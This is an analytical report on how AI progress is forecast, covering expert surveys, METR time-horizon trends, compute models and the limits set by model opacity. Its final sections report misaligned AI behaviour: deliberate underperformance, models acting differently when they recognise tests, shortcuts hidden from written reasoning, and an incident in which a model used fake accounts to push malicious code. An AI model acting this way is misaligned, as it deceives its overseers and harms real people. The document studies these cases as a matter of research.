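In LEAP's forecasts, 49% of the total variance comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. The spread of a typical expert's forecast is therefore about √0.49, or 70%, of the spread of the whole panel's, so a policymaker who consults only one expert gets a range that is too narrow.

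Experts disagree widely about some outcomes for 2040. A quarter of them thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs, while another quarter thought the share would be below 10%. A quarter put the probability that AI will help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

Knowledge of the subject explains little of this variation. The LEAP researchers found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. In the 2023 survey, neither years of work in AI nor number of citations made a significant difference to when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia, however, expected it about 11 years earlier than everyone else.

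The total variance also leaves out any mistake that all the experts share. In 2025, both the optimists and the pessimists on the panel could have had the same wrong idea of how AI learns mathematics, and neither part of the variance would have shown it.

Karger and colleagues studied why people disagree about AI's economic effects. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked people how likely each scenario was and what the economy would look like if it happened. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Even so, the median forecast in every group, including AI company staff and the public, was US economic growth of 2.5% a year, not far above the 1.7% to 2% in ordinary long-range forecasts.

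In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or months and outperforms every freelance programmer. Economists who assumed this still expected changes with historical precedents. They forecast that by 2050 the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households would hold 80% of all wealth. The experts as a whole attributed about half of the fall in the labour force, or around ten million jobs, to AI. Economists' forecasts for this scenario were much more uncertain than their ordinary ones.

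The economists may well be right to expect gradual change, and they gave good reasons for it, namely slow adoption and the modest effects of earlier technologies. But experts disagree mostly about the effects of highly capable AI, so news about AI models won't settle the argument. Two economists could see the same AI systems arrive in 2030 and still disagree about what those systems will have changed by 2050.

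### Eight weeks of arguing about AI risk

People disagree even more about whether AI could destroy humanity, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out why. In spring 2023 it recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics for an adversarial collaboration. The worried participants were specialists, many of them recommended by the project's funder or by people in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

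The median worried participant put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether independent testers would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that answering a question like this would close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

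Simple arithmetic explains part of this. A consistent forecaster's estimate today is an average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, so

chance of catastrophe after a yes ≤ chance of catastrophe today ÷ chance of a yes

If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and the chance of a yes at 10%, a yes could raise their estimate to at most 1.2%, still far below 20%. A single answer could raise it to 10% only if the sceptic now gives that answer at most a 1.2% chance. So the sceptics could be wrong and still change their minds very little by 2030, unless something happens that they consider nearly impossible. Worried people can move further, because a reassuring answer could in principle take them from 20% to almost nothing, but they thought few of the questions could produce an answer that reassuring.

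The two groups disagreed less about the next thousand years. The worried participants gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the sceptics gave 30%, even though their estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that dramatic claims need strong evidence. The worried participants thought that building something smarter than people was dangerous in itself. Participants brought these outlooks to the question about 2100, and eight weeks of debate did little to change them. In the 2022 tournament, too, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates for 2100.

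### Do the answers still carry information?

Grace gives two reasons for listening to AI researchers even if their forecasts are unreliable. First, the survey disproves the once common claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. Second, she argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The first argument is sound because it uses the survey only as a record of opinion. The second depends on the researchers' guesses being more accurate than the alternatives, which nobody has shown for dates like 2060. Grace says the results are rough and should prompt closer study of the problem.

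Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, since any bias from the wording should affect each survey in roughly the same way. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The change is also large compared with one of the framing effects. Respondents who gave probabilities tended towards later dates, but in 2023 even their date for an even chance was earlier than the combined sample's had been in 2022. For every task, the forecast wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023.

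But the direction of change isn't a dependable guide to AI progress either. Language models improved greatly between 2016 and 2022, yet the estimated date for full automation moved 28 years further into the future. Of the 18 shorter-term milestones that all three surveys covered, respondents in the later surveys put 15 further off than respondents in 2016 had. The shift in 2023 came right after ChatGPT's release, when AI was in the news every day, so it may partly reflect excitement.

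A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. If experts keep moving their dates earlier, they are probably reacting too slowly, which would fit Todd's finding that most of them underestimated recent progress. This is a reason to lean a little earlier than the experts do, but it doesn't show how much earlier, and the evidence is limited because few surveys have been repeated and one large move was toward later dates.

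The dates still rule out the claims that experts expect AGI within ten years or that they dismiss it as science fiction. The combined forecasts reach a 20% chance between 2031 and 2051, whether they are based on tasks, occupations, the merged answers or LEAP's AGI question, and none exceeds 80% before 2100. Even this conclusion depends somewhat on how the question is worded. Among researchers asked for the probability of full automation of labour within 50 years, the median answer was 10%.

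## How far ahead can trends and models be extended?

Forecasters who don't want to rely on opinion can extend a measured trend in AI progress or model what drives it. The results don't depend on the wording of a survey question, but forecasters still have to choose which years to fit, decide what value of the measure would amount to AGI, and assume a future rate of progress.

### METR's task time horizon

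The best-known trend is in METR's task time horizon. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their typical time as the length of each task. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. For every model, METR fits a curve that relates its success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

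Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about a tenth of the 50% time horizon if β is 0.6. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the measure describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

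Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the 50% time horizon, put it at around 50 minutes for the best models and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The same group's *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days, so changing part of the task set shortened the estimate by a fifth.

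The seven-month trend soon turned out to be too slow. Extended from 50 minutes in March 2025, it gives about two and a half hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even forecasts that allowed for a faster trend were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she forecast in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that was much too conservative.

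### From three hours to ten years

In May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the Mythos preview had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person roughly 3 hours. We can start from that figure to estimate when AI will manage tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) or ten years (20,000 hours). The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target length to the starting length.

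| Target at 80% success | Doublings | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 5.8 | 23 months | 41 months | 18 months |
| 20,000 hours | 12.7 | 51 months | 89 months | 38 months |

Both doubling times are defensible, since seven months is the long-run average and four is close to the figure since 2023. Counting from May 2026, a four-month doubling time puts the month-long task in April 2028 and the ten-year task in August 2030, while a seven-month doubling time puts them in autumn 2029 and October 2033. The gap between the two forecasts is more than twice as long for the ten-year task because each extra doubling widens it by three months.

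An error in the starting value matters less. If the true time horizon in May 2026 was half as long as estimated, every forecast date becomes later by one doubling time, which is four or seven months, no matter how distant the target is.

The rate could also change. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The month-long task then comes after 18 months and the ten-year task after 30. No target takes more than 40 months, because the sum 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on never exceeds 40. The 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027* allowed for a speed-up of this kind. Assuming one leads to an early date almost regardless of the starting point or the target, so the assumption needs strong evidence of its own.

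There is some evidence that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the range from two to 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. This is a reason to distrust growth rates that include that range, but it doesn't suggest that progress is about to slow.

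### When the test runs out

A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly everything in it, so its scores no longer show further progress. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR's tasks saturated after about a year. In March 2026, none of them took a person more than 30 hours, so even the nearer target in the worked example was more than five times as long as the longest task METR could test.

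Estimates of the longest time horizons depend heavily on a few tasks and on the analyst's choices. When METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven. METR also altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its time horizon to nine hours, because the fitted curve became steeper.

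The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. About a fifth of such estimates are probably wrong by more than a factor of four.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analyst couldn't rule out that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the growth rate.

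By June 2026, METR could no longer find the limit of the best models' abilities. After testing Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, METR (2026) concluded that it would need more hard tasks to put an upper bound on what the model could do. In November, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended work.

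*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some AI abilities kept growing exponentially on tasks a computer can check, but that models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Forecasts of when AI will take over research depend on the models' judgment in this kind of work, for which there is no long series of past results to extend.

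### From test scores to useful work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times on them are new to the project. Ordinary jobs involve colleagues, background knowledge and goals that nobody can score automatically. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing time horizons projected from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in real work and 41 times as long as those Google saw.

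Some of that gap probably comes from the projection, which gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. METR had measured about three hours in May, so reaching that figure would take three doublings in less than four months, far faster than METR's own trend.

Even if the gap really is 33-fold, it would take five doublings to close, so real work would trail the tests by 20 months at the faster rate and 35 months at the slower one. That is a modest delay for a forecast about 2040. A slower growth rate in real work would matter much more. Naam thinks OpenAI's figures from June to October show slower growth, but four months at one company is too short a period to establish it.

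The research group Epoch AI has also compared scores with real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Revenue has followed test scores more closely. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index, or roughly every year of progress. But this trend can't be extended far. Starting from Anthropic's $65 billion in September 2026, it reaches $65 trillion in September 2029, more than half of what the world now produces in a year. Growth has to slow before then unless AI transforms the economy, and we can't tell from the trend which will happen.

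### Biological anchors

Before AI models could do long tasks, forecasters had no trend in task length to extend. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, started from the human brain instead. Her draft report estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. She called her comparisons with nature biological anchors.

She first estimated the computing power of the brain. Plausible figures ran from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and she used 10¹⁵ as a central value. She then estimated the computation needed for training. At the central value, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 30. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution may have performed about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to intermediate estimates, which were based mainly on how much data neural networks of different sizes need.

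She then projected when such amounts would become affordable. She assumed the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP. Weighting all the anchors together, she got an even chance of transformative AI by the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own estimate to about 2040.

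At those rates, the computation that a developer can effectively buy grows tenfold about every two and a half years. The 17 orders of magnitude between a human lifetime and evolution then correspond to more than 40 years, and the four orders of magnitude in the estimates of the brain's speed correspond to ten. This is why Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague, thought the method was better for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. Evolution produced human intelligence through an undirected process, so researchers should be able to produce it with less computation.

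The upper bound holds only if computation is the main obstacle, an assumption that failed in an earlier forecast. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. They passed his figure in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to make them think like people. More recently, Google's PaLM language model, published in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That exceeded the lower end of Cotra's range, a human lifetime's worth of computation, but PaLM wasn't transformative. Cotra had expected AI to learn less efficiently than a child and gave that anchor little weight.

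### Why computing power isn't enough

Cotra's report was probably least accurate in its assumption about algorithmic progress, the development of methods that achieve the same result with less computation. Cunningham and colleagues cited an estimate in 2026 of a threefold gain each year. Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on a common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and estimated a yearly gain of about sixfold. The table shows how much more a fixed amount of computing power could achieve at each rate.

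| Rate of algorithmic progress | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years (Cotra, 2020) | 1.3 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Threefold a year | 3 times | 243 times | 59,000 times |
| Sixfold a year | 6 times | 7,800 times | 60 million times |

Two forecasters could agree on how many chips companies will own in 2036 and still differ by a factor of a thousand on what those chips could do, if they assumed different rates of improvement. Neither rate is likely to hold for ten years, but we don't know when the pace will change.

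Algorithms also may not improve independently of computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Their experiments on small models and other research explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. If that is typical, a slowdown in chip supply would also slow algorithmic progress, and forecasts that multiply the two trends as if they were independent would be wrong.

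AI's own contribution to research makes computing power an even poorer guide to progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. A forecaster who looked only at Anthropic's chip purchases would have missed this effect.

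The evidence for the doubling is hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but says the public models alone would also fit a single jump with an otherwise unchanged rate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the result disproves the view that a chip shortage would prevent extra research labour from producing any speed-up in progress. It doesn't rule out a shortage that starts to matter later, which he always found more plausible.

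### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built a model that includes this feedback. It simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI together improve AI, which can then do more of the research. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The later milestones are a superhuman AI researcher, then an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work, and finally superintelligence.

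To get dates from the simulation, the authors have to say how capable an automated coder is. At first they used METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite number would be enough. In summer 2026 they began to give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They also published a simplified version, in which the uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace:

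months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, put the current uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at five months, which gives 21 months. The table uses his figure of 20 and varies the other two inputs.

| Uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 months | 44 months |
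| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months |

All the figures in the first column have some support. An experiment by METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in April 2026, but people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. Uncertainty about the current uplift therefore makes the forecast range from nine months to almost four years, even if the trend continues. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's central value, adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's answer.

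After the automated coder arrives, the model's results depend most on how fast AI improves at research taste, the judgment to choose experiments worth running. The forecasts also depend on intuition. One author at the AI Futures Project, comparing his views with Kokotajlo's, guessed that their biggest difference outside the model's inputs was their intuition about how soon coding agents would reach the automated coder milestone.

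Some of the strongest disagreement with the original forecast came from FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped produce it. FutureSearch predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Naam also criticized the task lengths in *AI 2027*, which he found to be more than 110 times those in OpenAI's and Google's internal work.

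Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they thought AGI was most likely to arrive in 2027, but their median dates were somewhat later, as they added in a note that November. At the end of 2025 they released a new model that predicted full automation of coding a few years later than before, mainly because they expected less help from AI before that point. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount.

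At the start of the year, Kokotajlo expected to wait almost four years for a milestone easier than a superhuman AI researcher. From METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of their old scenario on that measure. Their November forecast, made after the report, predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

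Good forecasters should revise their forecasts in response to news, and the published revisions to this one went in both directions. But a year of news removed most of the expected wait. The model is therefore useful for working out what a new measurement implies, and much less useful for setting dates that someone could plan around for several years.

### How long each method has been tested

Nobody has tested any of these methods on AI over ten years. The table gives the longest period over which we can compare each method's forecasts with what happened. It also includes the cost trends that Farmer and Lafond studied in other technologies.

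| Method | Period tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend | About a year from March 2025 | Much too slow |
| *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 to July 2026 | Real progress at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 to 2026 | Main forecast not yet due, algorithms improved much faster than assumed |
| Moravec's comparison with the brain | 1988 to 2010 | Right about hardware, wrong about AI |
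| Cost trends in other technologies | Up to 20 years | Errors grew at about the expected rate but were larger |

In the two tests that began in 2025, METR's long-run trend was too slow, and the scenario, which predicted an acceleration, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that if progress on its measures as a whole continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rapid takeoff would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

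Extending a trend is still worthwhile for the next year or so. After 12 months, forecasts that assume doubling times of four and seven months differ by a factor of 2.4, about the same as the possible error in the time horizons themselves. After ten years, they differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

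## How does the opacity of AI models limit prediction?

Trends in test scores show what finished AI models can do, but not why. These models are opaque, so developers can't work out everything a model will be able to do, or how it will behave, from its design and data. They have to train it and then test it. This is manageable for forecasts about next year, because people can soon test next year's models, but it is a bigger problem for forecasts about 2050.

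### Training error and abilities

Language models learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Researchers call a model's average error at this its loss, and scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers use more computation. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the usual form:

L = α × C^(−β)

L is the part of the loss that training can remove, C is the amount of computation, and researchers find α and β by fitting the curve to smaller models. If β is 0.05, ten times as much computation lowers L by 11%. This pattern has been so regular that Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value.

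Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. A model could lower its loss by getting slightly better at everything or much better at chemistry, and the scaling law doesn't show which will happen. To forecast whether a model will write working software, a forecaster also has to predict its performance on that task from its loss, and that prediction is much less reliable.

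*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, got worse as the loss improved, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend.

The text used to measure a model's loss can change the forecast. On one question-answering test, one set of training data looked better than another when researchers measured the loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had used, and gave three examples where the groups found different trends. In one, the second group's models were too similar in loss for the trend to be visible.

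The figure of 18 out of 46 comes from one set of models, so we can't infer from it what share of abilities is predictable in general. Lourie and colleagues think that better techniques may make more tasks predictable. For now, a forecaster has to check each task separately, which is impossible for tasks that no existing model can do at all.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models below a certain size did no better than guessing, while larger ones did well. They called these abilities emergent. If abilities really appear this way, tests of small models won't show what larger ones will do.

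Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model's chance of getting each part right is independent of the others, steady progress on the parts looks like a sudden jump in the score for whole answers.

| Accuracy on each part | Chance that all ten are right |
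|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A forecaster who tracked the first column would have predicted the improvement. Todd made a similar mistake by dismissing very low benchmark scores, since a rise from 0.1% to 3% is barely visible on an ordinary graph.

The reply helps forecasters choose what to measure, but it doesn't make the jumps unimportant. A program with one wrong line may not run, so its users care about the second column. Lourie and colleagues also cite later work in which some jumps remained "stubbornly emergent" however they were scored. Both sides were partly right, and nobody has a theory that predicts which abilities will appear suddenly.

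### Newer ways to predict scores

Hu and colleagues tried to predict models' scores without a theory. They trained a small neural network on the training histories of other models, so that it could learn the different ways that models improve. They then showed it the first 20% of a new training run and had it predict the model's scores for the rest. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard curve, even though they had given the standard curve the true future loss. Its 80% prediction ranges were also well calibrated, containing 77.6% of the results.

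The table shows the average errors, in percentage points, on three of the tests. The baseline always predicts the average score from the training data.

| Test | Baseline | Standard curve | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The new method almost removes the error on the first test and barely helps on the last.

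It also predicts only a short way ahead. Going from 20% of a training run to the end is a fivefold increase in computation, and Ho and colleagues estimate that a year's improvement in algorithms alone has the effect of a larger increase. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which is small by current standards. When Hu and colleagues moved to models with different data, sizes and designs, the standard curves' errors were about four times as large as on repeat runs of familiar models. The new method did better, but the result is a reason for caution about forecasts for 2040, when designs may be much less familiar than these.

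*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method that estimates models' ability from tests they have already mastered, by having judges compare their work in pairs. The method kept working for models stronger than those used to calibrate it. But it underestimated the mathematical ability of a new kind of model, the reasoning models of early 2025, which had improved sharply in a way earlier models hadn't. Many human forecasters also underestimated these models' mathematical ability.

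### What today's models can do

A test score shows what a model did under certain conditions, and the model may be able to do more. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance, for example by giving it better instructions, more tools, more time or more attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem one time in 50. A tester who lets it try once has a 2% chance of seeing a solution, but the chance rises to 98% if the tester allows 200 attempts and has a program that recognises a correct answer.

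Some models might also underperform on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

Developers have trouble establishing how capable their own models currently are, even with full access to them. By February 2026 Anthropic's models had saturated its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the models could automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

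Access to more evidence didn't remove the doubt. Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data for a second review in the autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But almost four months after that date, it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also reported that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

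Elicitation that improves over time distorts long forecasts more than a constant error in measured ability does, because it makes the measured growth rate wrong. Suppose the true task time horizon of AI models quadruples in two years, but testers elicit only half of it at the start and 80% at the end. They will measure growth by a factor of 6.4 and conclude that the time horizon doubles every nine months, when it actually doubles every twelve. Over ten years, the measured rate gives about ten times as much growth as the true rate.

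### Forecasting rare behaviour

Forecasts about the effects of AI also depend on how models behave, including what they do very rarely. If a company tests a model on 1,000 requests and none produces a dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At a billion requests a day, that rate would mean three million dangerous answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from such a test. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may work if someone repeats it often enough. The researchers therefore estimate the probability that each request produces the dangerous answer. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest one tends to rise in a regular way as the number of different requests grows:

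−log p(n) = A × n^(−d)

Here p(n) is roughly the probability for the most dangerous of n requests. The researchers find A and d from the ten most dangerous requests in the test.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests works one time in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works one time in a thousand. The base-10 logarithm of that probability has halved, from −6 to −3. Under the formula, it will halve again with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

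| Number of different requests | Logarithm | Chance that the most dangerous one works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 3% |
| 100,000 | −0.75 | 18% |

By testing only 1,000 requests, a company could learn that someone who tries 100,000 will probably find one that works nearly a fifth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast the results of large tests from smaller ones, using several of Anthropic's models and requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, less than half as often as a simpler statistical method.

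Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When the small test had shown no bad choice, which is when a forecast was most needed, their average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's answers may not match its behavior in more open-ended situations.

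The method is useful to a company about to release a model, but it extrapolates to more requests rather than to a later date. It also assumes that the model stays the same and that the requests in use resemble those in the test, but people who want to misuse a model change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, whereas companies handle billions a day. A line fitted to one model also does not predict how its successor will behave.

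### Models that recognise tests

Jones and colleagues' assumption also fails if a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. A 2026 incident shows how hard it is to tell whether this has happened. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

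XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Better training should also improve their behavior in ordinary use, but greater awareness of tests may not, so the two explanations lead to very different forecasts.

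Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%. If its successor behaves no better in real situations but recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.5%. The measured rate would fall tenfold without any real improvement in safety, and extrapolating that trend to 2035 would make the forecast even less accurate.

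Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or merely taught them to do well on safety benchmarks. She also says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

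### Written reasoning that leaves things out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of bad behaviour. This is one of the few ways to learn about a model's workings without interpreting its internal numbers. But training can make the written reasoning less informative.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to get a high score without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61% during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from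 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though this was one small run that produced no released model. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was becoming more honest. The model's reasoning was a guide to its behavior until a detail of training changed, and a forecaster outside Google would have had no way of knowing about that detail.

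Cheng also notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist yet, and forecasters can't extrapolate a trend in a property that nobody has thought to measure.

There are reasons to trust AI models' written reasoning on hard problems. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), from Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, sets out the argument that if a model can't solve a problem without writing out its steps, the text must contain the relevant information. The researchers note that people may still not understand the text, although in practice models tend to reason in ordinary language. They are also studying how far the argument applies to new designs, including ones that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers. We may therefore learn little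 from today's written reasoning about how people will be able to monitor AI in 2045.

### Safe because of limited ability

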